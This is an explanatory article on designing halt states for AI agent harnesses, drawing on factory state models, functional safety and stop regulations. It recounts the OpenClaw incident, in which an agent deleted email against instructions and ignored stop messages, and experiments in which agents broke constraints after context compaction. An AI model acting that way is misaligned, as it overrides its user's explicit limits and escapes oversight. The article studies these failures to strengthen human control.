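# Paused, degraded and awaiting-reauthorization states for AI agents

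## Agent runs, states and why "running" and "failed" are not enough

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, such as reading files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. A run can last for hours, and events during it may interrupt or limit the agent's work without ending the run in success or failure. The operator (the person responsible for the agent while it is in service) may want to check something before the agent goes further. A service that the agent relies on may go down, or the agent's password for it may expire. An *intermediate state* is any condition other than normal running from which the run can still continue. The three that matter most for agents are paused, degraded and awaiting reauthorization.

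### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one of them, known as a tool call. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, treats that message as the sign that the loop has ended and control has returned to the user. The message may be the finished answer or a question to the user. The loop ends the same way in both cases, so its ending doesn't show whether the agent is done or waiting for a reply.

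The *harness* is the program around the model. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. The harness gives the model access to files and the command line, runs the loop, and checks permissions.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes that a harness must have a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what text reaches the model, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The last condition matters most here. A model may ignore the instruction "Never delete a file", but its compliance doesn't matter if the harness offers no delete tool or holds every deletion until a person approves it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise describes permissions as sorting actions into automatic, approval-only and prohibited. It also places the record of where a task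 stands in the harness, outside the model, so a run can have a state that the model's output alone cannot change.

### States, transitions and guards

A finite-state machine describes a process as a fixed list of states, exactly one of which holds at any moment, and a list of permitted moves between them, called *transitions*. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the move can happen. For example, a washing machine goes from "spinning" to "door unlocked" only if the drum has stopped. A *terminal state* has no transitions out of it. Most of the value of such a description comes from ruling out every move that isn't on the list.

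*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, has a small state machine for sessions. A session starts as pending and then runs. It can move between running and paused, and its terminal states are stopped, completed and failed. The agent's code has to run a check at set points. If the session is paused, the check blocks until someone resumes the session; if someone has stopped it, the check raises an error and the work ends.

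The same framework can also hold an individual action until a person allows or denies it, but none of its six states represents that wait. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for systems of many agents, has a state for it, "escalated", in which work halts until an accountable person or an independent authority decides. An escalated run may return to execution, planning or authorization, or it may be terminated or fail. It cannot go straight to "completed", so a person's approval cannot replace the check that the work succeeded.

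Names like these vary from one framework to the next, and a name settles very little. What defines a state is the answer to three questions:

- What may the agent still do?
- What is preserved?
- Whose action ends the state?

If pausing an agent also stops its helpers in one product but leaves them working in another, "paused" refers to two different states.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident, with a description of the screenshot. The agent started running commands to trash the mail. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do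 not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, and Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

The reason the typed commands failed is fairly well documented because the relevant code is public. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before this code change, the harness recognized the command "/stop" and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt). Messages had to match exactly, apart from capitals and surrounding spaces, and none of Yue's did. Assuming Yue was running an unmodified version with this list, the harness would have treated all three messages as ordinary conversation and left the model to act on them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that several commenters pointed out that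 a bare "stop" would have worked.

The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, but still included a test asserting that "do not do that" should *not* halt anything. Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 then added that phrase too, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), which do not mention Yue.

One word on the old list deserves a second look. Typing "wait" aborted the run. The harness had no way to take "wait" at its meaning, so it did the nearest thing it could, which was to end the work. (The word is missing from the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, its current documentation.)

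It is much less certain why the agent began deleting. Yue attributes it to *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a conversation gets close to that limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Information that compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Yue wrote that the workflow had been fine on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the original instruction was lost in the process.

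That may well be right, but it is Yue's own diagnosis, and Yue did not consider the matter settled. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue describes having deleted every "be proactive" instruction in the agent's files beforehand, perhaps missing one, and not having figured that part out yet. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's reply when Yue confronted it, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This fits poorly with a lost instruction, but it is weak evidence because Yue's question had just restated the instruction to the model. The extent of the damage is also unclear. The agent's message mentions hundreds of emails; Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the entire inbox was deleted; and AI Incident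 Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete.

Yue's explanation at least describes something that happens. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 open-weight model, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and told it not to act until instructed. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to resume but did not authorize any deletion.

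Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction and deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. The other 2 were among the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

Newer models have the same problem. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran several frontier models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In logs of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as specifications of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can re-read its half-finished work from disk, while a rule typed into the chat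 exists only there. The same is true of an instruction such as "Wait for my approval" when a user types it into the chat.

Preserving the instruction better helps, but the agent may still violate it. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that copies such constraints out of the conversation and appends them to the summary. It kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary methods. In the inbox experiment, however, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even when the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction.

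A "wait" that exists only in the conversation is a request to the model, which compaction can remove and the model can ignore. A state is enforced by the harness. If the harness had enforced Yue's arrangement, it would have run searches and reads as usual but blocked every command that moved or deleted mail until Yue approved through a channel the model could not write to. After the incident, the agent saved Yue's rule to its memory file, which survives compaction according to Tom's Hardware, but the model can still ignore the rule.

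### A record-copying run

A hypothetical example shows what is missing when "running" and "failed" are the only labels. A company has an agent copy 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in 80 batches of 500. While it works, the agent holds a write lock on the old database so that nobody can change a record during the move. Its login credential is valid for 60 minutes. It has also started a sub-agent, a second agent working under it, which emails customers whose records fail to copy.

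Something interrupts the run during batch 32. The first 31 batches are complete, with 15,500 records copied. The other 24,500 still need to be copied, though nobody has yet checked whether any of the 500 in batch 32 arrived.

If the harness keeps reporting "running", the operator's screen looks the same as it did five minutes earlier, and the operator has no reason to investigate. The old database stays locked, so no customer can change an address. The credential gets closer to expiring while nothing is being copied. The sub-agent, which nobody has halted, may mistake the unfinished batch for a failed one and write to 500 customers about a problem when the batch is only delayed.

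Reporting "failed" is worse in some ways. Failed is a terminal state, so this run cannot continue, and the orchestrator (the software that starts and coordinates runs) can only start a new one from the first record. The new run copies 15,500 records again, which creates duplicates if the new database accepts them. If it rejects them, the sub-agent has to email people about 15,500 failures. If the harness releases the lock when the run fails, customers start editing the old records, and the copies already made go out of date. If it doesn't, the lock stays in place after the only run that needed it has ended.

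Neither label tells the operator what to do next, which depends on what the interruption was. The operator may have halted the run to look at a suspicious record, in which case all it needs is permission to carry on. If the email service has broken down, the copying need not halt at all. And if the credential has expired, no amount of pressing "resume" will help. Each of these calls for a different state:

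- **Paused:** the run takes no new actions, its work is saved, and its authority is unchanged.
- **Degraded:** the run continues with less capability or less permission than normal.
- **Awaiting reauthorization:** the run has halted because its authority to continue is missing, has expired or has been withdrawn, and only a new grant can restore it.

For the copying run, the three questions then have definite answers.

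| State and cause | What may the agent still do? | What is preserved? | Whose action ends the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused: the operator is checking a record | Nothing new | Its place after batch 31, in a stored copy (a checkpoint), and its credential until that expires | The operator's |
| Degraded: the email service is down | Copy records, but send no email | The copying itself, and a list of customers still to be emailed | The harness's, once email works again |
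| Awaiting reauthorization: the credential has expired | Nothing that needs the credential, so no copying | Its place after batch 31, but not its right to continue | That of whoever may issue a new credential |

Whether to keep the write lock during a halt is a harder decision. Keeping it protects the copy but prevents customers from changing their records. Releasing it lets them make changes again, but the 15,500 copied records may then no longer match the originals.

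## How factory machines distinguish held, suspended, stopped and aborted

Packaging engineers dealt with a similar labelling problem long before AI agents existed. On a bottling line, separate machines, often from several manufacturers, fill the bottles, cap them and pack them into cases. When one machine halts, the line's operators and control software need information about why it halted and whether it will restart by itself. PackML (Packaging Machine Language) gives every machine on the line the same set of states, so that "held" means the same thing whoever built the machine.

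PackML derives from ISA-88, a 1995 standard for batch control from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Batch control covers processes such as mixing paint, where a plant follows a recipe for one vat and then repeats it for the next. According to Beckhoff USA Community's *TR88.00.02 Implementation Pack ML*, ISA-88 suited those processes but not machines that constantly start and stop. OMAC, an association of machine builders, their suppliers and their customers, adapted the standard for such machines. PackML's 2005 version expanded its 10 states to the present 17. ISA adopted PackML in 2008 as technical report TR88.00.02 and revised it in 2015 and again in 2022, when it published the current edition, *Machine and Unit States*.

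### Seventeen states and one cycle

Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes*, a manual page for the company's PackML software, lists all 17 states. They fall into five groups:

- Normal cycle: idle, starting, execute, completing, complete, resetting
- Hold: holding, held, unholding
- Suspension: suspending, suspended, unsuspending
- Stop: stopping, stopped
- Abort: aborting, aborted, clearing

Suppose a bottle filler has an order for 10,000 bottles. It begins in the idle state, free of errors and waiting for a Start command. That command moves it to starting, where it gets ready, for example by filling its tank. It then moves automatically to execute and fills the bottles. After the last bottle, it shuts the process down in completing, then stays in complete until it receives a Reset command. In resetting, it tries to clear any remaining errors and returns to idle if it succeeds.

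Beckhoff USA Community explains that the complete state shows a machine has finished its job before it returns to idle. Without that state, a controller that sends Start and later finds the machine in idle can't tell whether the job has finished or not begun. The 2022 edition offers a second way to tell, a Complete command. If the machine is idle and that was the last command, the cycle is over. The end of an agent's loop is ambiguous in the same way.

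### Waiting states and acting states

In a *wait state*, the machine has reached a defined set of conditions and maintains them. In an *acting state*, it carries out processing steps, either for a finite time or until some condition is met. Idle, complete, held, suspended, stopped and aborted are wait states, and the other 11 are acting states. Execute is a slightly unusual acting state because it can last all day. PLCopen's *The Mapping of the OMAC PackML State Diagram to IEC 61131-3* classifies it separately, as a "dual state".

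According to Schneider Electric, an acting state must follow every wait state, so a held machine has to pass through unholding before it can return to execute.

The state model treats halting and resuming as processes that take time. A filling machine can't stop cleanly in an instant if its bottles are half full and its valves are open. It stays in the "holding" state while it deals with them, so an operator who sees "holding" knows that the machine has accepted the command but may still be moving. It changes to "held" once that work is finished.

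Agents have the same gap. If the operator halts the record-copying run during batch 32, the new database may keep writing rows for several seconds. A harness that displays "paused" as soon as the operator clicks the button shows the wrong state for those seconds. It needs a "pausing" state that lasts until the database responds.

### Held and suspended

The OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, part of a specification for exchanging PackML data between machines, describes a held machine as "waiting for internal process conditions to clear" and a suspended one as "waiting for external process conditions to clear". In either state, the machine may run empty but may not make product.

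A machine enters the holding state when something inside it requires a pause, such as a low supply of material or a minor fault that an operator has to fix. Either the machine or an operator can trigger this. The machine leaves the held state once the internal cause has cleared or an operator gives the Unhold command.

A machine suspends because of something outside it, usually a fault in a neighbouring machine. It is *blocked* if the equipment downstream can't take its output, and *starved* if too little product arrives from upstream. The machine's own sensors can detect this, or software supervising the whole line can order the suspension. When outside conditions return to normal, the machine typically resumes without an operator. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* (2025), the manual for a software library that implements the 2022 edition, describes blocked and starved as two yes-or-no flags that the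 machine reports alongside its state, rather than as extra states.

What counts as "inside" the machine takes some interpretation. According to Automation World's *PackML and Machine-to-Machine Communication*, which reports a talk by OMAC's chairman, Ron MacDonald, a machine that packs cases is held when it runs out of cartons. The cartons come from outside the machine, but an operator has to load them. If the same machine runs out of bottles to pack, it is starved, and the problem has to be fixed at another machine. Beckhoff USA Community suggests asking whether an operator must do anything to keep the machine in execute. If not, the machine doesn't need a held state.

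ISA-95, which covers the exchange of orders between a company's business systems and its factory floor, uses "held" and "suspended" differently from PackML. In the OPC Foundation's *6.2.5 ISA95InterruptedStateMachineType*, a constraint puts a job order in the held state, and a deliberate decision puts it in the suspended state. If an operator deliberately pauses work, the machine would be held under PackML, but the order would be suspended under ISA-95.

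### Stopped and aborted

Stopped and aborted machines are both out of production, but they return to it by different steps. A stopped machine has come to a controlled halt after a Stop command. It needs a Reset to reach idle and then a Start to begin work.

An aborted machine has made a rapid safe stop because of a fault, an Abort command or someone pressing the emergency stop. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType* specifies that the machine keeps the information about what went wrong and can leave the aborted state only on an explicit Clear command, after a person has corrected the fault. Clearing puts the machine in the stopped state, so it still needs the Reset and Start commands.

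| State | Usual cause | What ends it | States on the way back to execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | A neighbouring machine | Outside conditions return to normal | Unsuspending |
| Held | A minor problem inside the machine, or an operator's decision | The problem clears, or an operator gives Unhold | Unholding |
| Stopped | A Stop command | Reset, then Start | Resetting, idle, starting |
| Aborted | A machine fault, an Abort command or an emergency stop | Repair and Clear, then Reset and Start | Clearing, stopped, resetting, idle, starting |

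The distinction also affects neighbouring machines. Beckhoff USA Community notes that when one machine aborts, the line controller may have to abort the machines on either side, but when one stops, the controller may only need to stop or suspend them. *State Models for Jobs and Job Supervisors* (Flater, Barkmeyer and Wallace, 1997), a survey for the US standards institute NIST, similarly says that in any control system with several levels, upper levels that can't tell faults from other stoppages will abort work unnecessarily. An orchestrator is one such upper level, and if a sub-agent reports only "halted", the orchestrator can't tell whether the other sub-agents should carry on.

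### Paused and held in ISA-88

None of PackML's 17 states is named "paused", but ISA-88 has both paused and held. According to Sepasoft's *Command and State Life Cycle*, documentation for a batch-control product, a paused procedure returns directly to running on a Resume command, while a held one needs a Restart command and passes through a restarting state first. An operator can put a paused procedure on hold but can't change a held one to paused.

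Flater and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of resources. A paused job keeps everything it has reserved, because the supervisor expects it to resume soon. A held job gives up its resources and its place in the schedule, and both have to be arranged again before it can continue.

The copying run's write lock is a resource in this sense. If the harness keeps the lock during a halt, the run is paused in Flater and colleagues' terms and can resume immediately. If the harness releases the lock, the run is held and must reacquire the lock and check the copied records for changes before it resumes.

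### Modes

A *mode* is the kind of work a machine is set up to do. PackML names three modes: production, for routine manufacture; maintenance, for running the machine independently of the rest of the line; and manual, for giving a person direct control of the machine's individual parts. Manufacturers can add others, such as cleaning or calibration.

The available states depend on the machine's mode. Production mode uses all 17. Maintenance mode has neither suspended nor complete, according to the OPC Foundation's *4.2.4 Standard Modes*, which makes sense if the machine is running separately from its neighbours and has no order to finish. Removing those two states and their associated acting states leaves 12. Manual mode has about nine, according to Beckhoff USA Community, because it lacks the hold states too.

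Beckhoff USA Community argues for a separate calibration mode rather than a single set of states with exceptions written into the program ("if calibrating, don't accept bottles"). A bottle that arrives during calibration could spoil the result, and a separate mode ensures that production code can't run then. In Beckhoff's library, a "mode manager" allows a switch between modes only from certain states. PLCopen describes three possible responses to a switch request while the machine is still in execute: ignore it, stop the machine first, or abort.

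Modes are fairly easy to apply to agents because the harness controls which tools the model has. The copying agent could have a rehearsal mode in which the harness replaces both databases with small local copies and removes the email tool. A rehearsal run doesn't wait for any outside service, so it doesn't need a suspended state.

PackML has no degraded state. A filling machine running at half speed is still in the Execute state. Beckhoff's library reports the machine's current speed and design speed separately from its state, and the operator has to compare the two.

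### A filler with two faults

Halts can overlap. Suppose the filler is in the execute state at 10:00 when the conveyor that takes its bottles away jams. Bottles back up to a sensor, the blocked flag comes on, and the filler goes through suspending to suspended. Once the conveyor is clear, the filler will restart by itself.

At 10:10, with the conveyor still jammed, one of the filler's nozzles begins to leak. This is an internal problem that needs an operator, so the filler should be held. But in the 2015 edition of the ISA report, no transition leads from suspended to holding. Unless someone stops or aborts the machine, it stays suspended until the jam clears, then starts up with a leaking nozzle. It can go into holding only after it has reached execute.

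The OPC Foundation's version adds the missing transition, in anticipation of future editions. With it, the filler goes into holding at 10:10. A technician replaces the nozzle and gives the Unhold command at 10:20, and the filler passes through unholding to execute. The conveyor is still jammed, so the filler suspends again almost at once. (If the nozzle had broken in a way that counted as a machine fault, the filler would have aborted, and the technician would have had to clear, reset and start it.)

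The filler can halt for two reasons but has only one state to represent both. Flater and colleagues prefer to record a fault separately, as an indicator that can accompany any of several states. A job can then be both "stopping" and "faulty", and once an operator has fixed the fault, the job continues what it was doing.

The same thing can happen to the copying run. It has copied 32 batches and is waiting for a rate limit (a service's cap on requests in a given period) to expire. Meanwhile, the harness counts the records in the new database and finds 15,988 where there should be 16,000. If the harness stores only one reason for the halt, either the timer restarts the run with 12 records missing, or the failed count replaces the rate limit as the stored reason. If it stores both, it can wait until both have cleared before resuming the run.

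### What carries over to agents

The copying run can halt in each of the ways that PackML distinguishes:

- A rate limit on the new database suspends it. The cause is outside the run and clears with time.
- If the old database goes offline, the run is starved of upstream data. That is also a suspension, though nobody may know how long it will last.
- A failed self-check, such as the missing 12 records, puts it in held, because someone has to find out what the run did wrong.
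- An operator's stop puts it in stopped.

An expired credential fits none of these states well. The cause is external, as in a suspension, but it won't clear by itself, and an operator's Unhold command can't renew the credential.

A more general objection is that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. An engineer can list every motion of a filler before anyone installs it, but an agent's model chooses each tool call after reading the result of the previous one.

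I think a harness can use states like PackML's without predicting an agent's tool calls, because PackML doesn't list a machine's motions either. A machine is in execute whenever it is doing what its mode calls for. The other states record why it isn't working and what it would take to resume, and a harness can track the same things for an agent.

The difference causes problems in the acting states. The engineer can write the filler's holding routine beforehand. A harness can do part of this for any agent by refusing new tool calls and waiting for the current one to return. Cleanup may require more steps, such as deleting the half of batch 32 that arrived, and these depend on what the model has done so far. The harness can either leave the partial work in place and record it, or let the model take further actions after the order to halt. The second option is hard to defend when the model was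 halted because its work failed a check.

Internal causes are also harder to tell from external ones in an agent than in a factory machine. A queue of bottles at a sensor has few possible explanations, but a failed tool call has many, such as a service outage or a malformed request from the model. If the harness mistakes an outage for an internal problem, it calls a person unnecessarily. Mistaking the model's error for an outage is worse, because the harness then retries the same bad request automatically, perhaps for hours. A harness that can't identify the cause should therefore hold the run.

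Finally, a run is more like a job than a machine, because it exists for one task, while a filler outlasts its orders. In Flater and colleagues' scheme, a stopped job is over, and its remaining tasks can continue only as a new job. A stopped job has ended at a checkpoint, but an aborted one leaves whatever it was working on in an unknown condition. If the operator stops the copying run after batch 32, a new run can begin with batch 33. If the run aborts during batch 32, the harness shouldn't let any new run write to the database until someone has found out which of that batch's 500 records arrived.

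## What makes a halted state safe

A harness can halt a run promptly and label the halt correctly, but still leave the system in a harmful state. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have long faced the same problem, because a plant full of hot reactants can be as dangerous halted as running. Their field is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly.

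### Safe states and trips

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. IEC 61511, the version for process plants such as refineries, applies the same definition to the process. Neither definition mentions stopping or switching off. A note in IEC 61508 adds that some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled.

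HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protective actions from active ones. A passive action, such as isolating part of a plant or removing its power, needs nothing further once it has happened, while an active one, such as supplying emergency cooling, has to continue.

Passive protection is often designed to *de-energize to trip*, where a trip is an automatic shutdown. Electric power holds a valve open against a spring, and the shutdown system cuts that power so the spring closes the valve. A broken cable or a power failure has the same effect, so these faults cause a shutdown instead of preventing one.

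The drawback is an occasional needless shutdown. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* classes a fault that could cause one of these "spurious trips" as a safe failure. A dangerous failure is one that may keep the safety system from acting when needed.

### The argument that stopping is always safe

De-energize to trip only works if the unpowered condition is a safe one. It is tempting to assume that this is true of any system, and of software in particular. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

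1. A system does harm only through its actions.
2. A halted system takes no further actions.
3. Whatever it had already set in motion halts with it.
4. Its surroundings can wait for as long as the halt lasts.

These nearly hold for a bench drill, which hurts nobody once the bit stops turning, but each fails for some other system.

Harm can also come from an action that ends, as with a nuclear reactor. Shutting it down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first roughly 6% of full output. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and three cores melted. Some chemical reactors have a similar weakness. HSE warns that reactions that give off heat may need cooling, stirring or an inhibiting chemical throughout, and that losing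 any one of these may start a runaway reaction.

A halt prevents further actions only if something enforces it. In the OpenClaw inbox case, nothing enforced it until Yue killed the processes.

An agent's earlier actions can still take effect after it has really halted. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a manual page on stopping machinery, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while the machine coasts to a stop. Similarly, a mail server will send an email in its queue even if the agent that wrote it no longer exists.

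The safety of a halted state depends partly on whether its surroundings also wait. If a car stops in a live motorway lane, the traffic behind it is still approaching at 110 km/h.

The argument still supports a presumption in favor of halting. If an operator has no idea what an agent is doing, halting it is probably the better choice, since most agents don't run processes that are dangerous to stop, such as reactor cooling. But the presumption no longer holds once something depends on the agent continuing, or on its releasing something it holds.

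### Process safety time

A halted state can also be safe for ten minutes but harmful after an hour. Plant engineers use *process safety time* to mean the time from an initial fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. A table in *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refinery trade magazine PTQ, divides this time into two parts. The *time to trip* runs from the fault until a measurement reaches the level that triggers a shutdown. The *available response time* runs from then until the equipment reaches its design limit.

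Suppose a pump fails at 12:00, and the pressure in a vessel reaches the trip level at 12:06 and the vessel's design limit at 12:10. The process safety time is ten minutes, but the shutdown system has only the last four minutes to act, including the time the valves take to close.

Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, discusses deliberately delaying the trip. If the valves in this example take one minute to close, the shutdown system can wait up to three minutes, less a margin for error, before it acts. The ordinary control system may be able to bring the pressure down in that time. The delay is most useful where a plant takes a long time to shut down and start up again. A protective stop has to be fast enough to prevent the harm, but making it any faster can interrupt a recovery already under way.

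### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. As Schneider Electric explains them, they differ in what happens to the power that drives the machine's moving parts:

- **Category 0** removes the power immediately. The standard's term for this is an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to a halt, then removes it.
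- **Category 2** brings the machine to a halt in the same controlled way but leaves the power on.

The designer chooses a stop category by assessing the machine's risks. In a category 1 stop, ABB's IRC5 robot controller uses the robot's motors to brake, then cuts their power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page of the controller's product manual.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's reference page, allows categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in the event of danger but not category 2. The likely reason is that after a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again.

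Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled part of a category 1 stop as "not safety-relevant", which suggests that a designer shouldn't count on it. If the braking fails, the power cut that follows has to provide the protection.

### Minimal risk conditions in automated driving

A car at speed needs its steering and brakes to stop well, so cutting the power is not a safe way to halt it. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the procedure that gets the car there. The manoeuvre corresponds to PackML's "holding" state and the condition to "held".

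UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can start bringing itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 160 metres.

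In its simplest form, this manoeuvre stops the car in its own lane, even though stopping there is not always safe. The rule allows this because the alternative is a moving car with nobody in control. The best stopping place within reach depends on what has failed. A car whose sensors and steering still work may get to the hard shoulder, while one with a steering fault may have to stop where it is. A stop that is tolerable for one car may not be tolerable for many at once, as when Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

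Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. A driverless car can't rely on a person in the driving seat to take over, so the system must reach a tolerable condition by itself. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them on the road, according to UN News (2026).

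The wording changed during drafting. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 amendment to the regulation, now numbered 185, that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" seems more accurate, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is safer than one driving on with a failed sensor, but its risk is hardly minimal.

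### Stopping the record-copying run

Suppose the copying run from the first section takes its write lock at 2:00 a.m. and needs 30 seconds per batch. Just before 2:16, partway through batch 32, the new database stops responding. The obvious emergency measure is to kill the agent's process, which leaves several things behind:

- **The lock.** If it belongs to the agent's database connection, the old database will release it on noticing that the connection has gone. That is usually quick when a process dies, but it can take hours if the agent's whole machine has dropped off the network. If the lock is a setting that the agent switched on, it stays on until someone switches it off.
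- **Half a batch.** If the agent sent the 500 records as a single transaction, the new database keeps all of them or none, though nobody yet knows which. If it sent them one at a time, perhaps 214 arrived.
- **The email queue.** The sub-agent is a separate process, so it survives and can still email the other 286 customers.

A controlled stop deals with these before it ends the process. The harness can carry out the whole sequence from a fixed script, without asking the model for anything:

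1. Refuse new tool calls from the agent and the sub-agent, and freeze the email queue. This comes first because nobody can recall a sent email.
2. Give the new database up to 30 seconds to finish or undo batch 32.
3. Count how many of the batch's records arrived, if the database will answer, and save the result with the run's checkpoint. If it won't, record the batch as unknown.
4. Release the lock, or set a time for releasing it.
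5. End both processes and revoke their credentials, even if the earlier steps failed.

The last step is equivalent to ABB's power cut after one second. Without it, a database that never responds could keep the run in the "stopping" state indefinitely.

The harness should also check the results directly. HSE advises plants to measure the flow of cooling water, not merely whether the pump has stopped, because a pump can run without moving water. In the copying run, the harness should query the old database to see whether the lock is still there, since the lock may remain after the agent's process has ended.

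How long the harness can safely keep the lock depends on when the lock starts to harm customers. Suppose the company's website stores customers' changes while the database is locked, but starts rejecting them after an hour. Customers are then harmed from 3:00, so the process safety time is about 44 minutes from the fault. The harness doesn't detect the fault until its request times out at 2:21, which leaves 39 minutes.

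Batches 32 to 80 need another 24 and a half minutes of copying, so a run that hasn't resumed by about 2:35 can't finish by 3:00. Holding the lock after that shuts customers out to protect a copy that won't finish in time. Unless the company is willing to have customers' changes rejected, the harness should release the lock at 2:35 and record the time for the later check of the copied records.

Leaving the release until the last minute is risky because the agent's 60-minute credential also expires at 3:00. If the harness needs that credential to remove the lock and tries at 3:01, it fails and the customers stay locked out. HSE makes the same point about active protection in plants, which depends heavily on electricity, air or cooling water and is vulnerable when they fail. A person relied on to release the lock may also fail to act. HSE typically assumes a one-in-ten chance that a plant operator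 will fail to take the correct action when a well-designed system calls for it.

A better arrangement is a lock that expires unless the harness renews it, say once a minute. This applies the de-energize-to-trip principle in software, because the lock expires if the harness crashes or loses its credential. It has the same drawback, since a short network fault can release the lock when nothing else is wrong.

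### Stop categories for agents

An agent's ability to act depends on both its running process and its credentials. If an operator stops only the process, any sub-agent with a copy of the credentials can keep acting. Revoking only the credentials may take a while to work, because some services accept a credential until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it.

| Category | Agent equivalent | When it fits | What it leaves |
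|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kill every process and revoke all credentials at once | Each further action would do more harm than an unfinished one | Possibly a lock, a partial batch and queued emails |
| 1 | Settle the current action, the queue and the lock, then kill and revoke | Most faults, and most stops that an operator orders | A recorded position, but no process or authority |
| 2 | Settle the current action and block new ones, but keep the process and credentials | A short check by an operator who expects the run to continue | A run that can resume at once, and anything it still holds |

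Yue ran to the Mac mini and made a category 0 stop. This was the right kind of stop because half-finished deletions were no worse than finished ones, and any delay could have meant more deleted mail.

Of the three, category 2 is the closest to "paused", and wenglor's restriction on it makes sense for agents too. An operator who halts an agent on suspicion of misbehaviour shouldn't leave its process running and its credentials valid, because only the harness's block on new actions would then prevent it from acting.

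### The stop provision in the EU AI Act

European law now uses the safety engineers' phrase "safe state". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under paragraph 4(e), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

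The Act doesn't define "safe state". Under the functional-safety meaning, a button that kills an agent's process would not be enough if it left customers locked out of their records. The copying run probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the provision wouldn't apply to it. But an agent that moved job applicants through a hiring system could leave similar problems and would probably be covered.

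The provision doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies the requirement from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the requirement applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For machinery, where the stop categories come from, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

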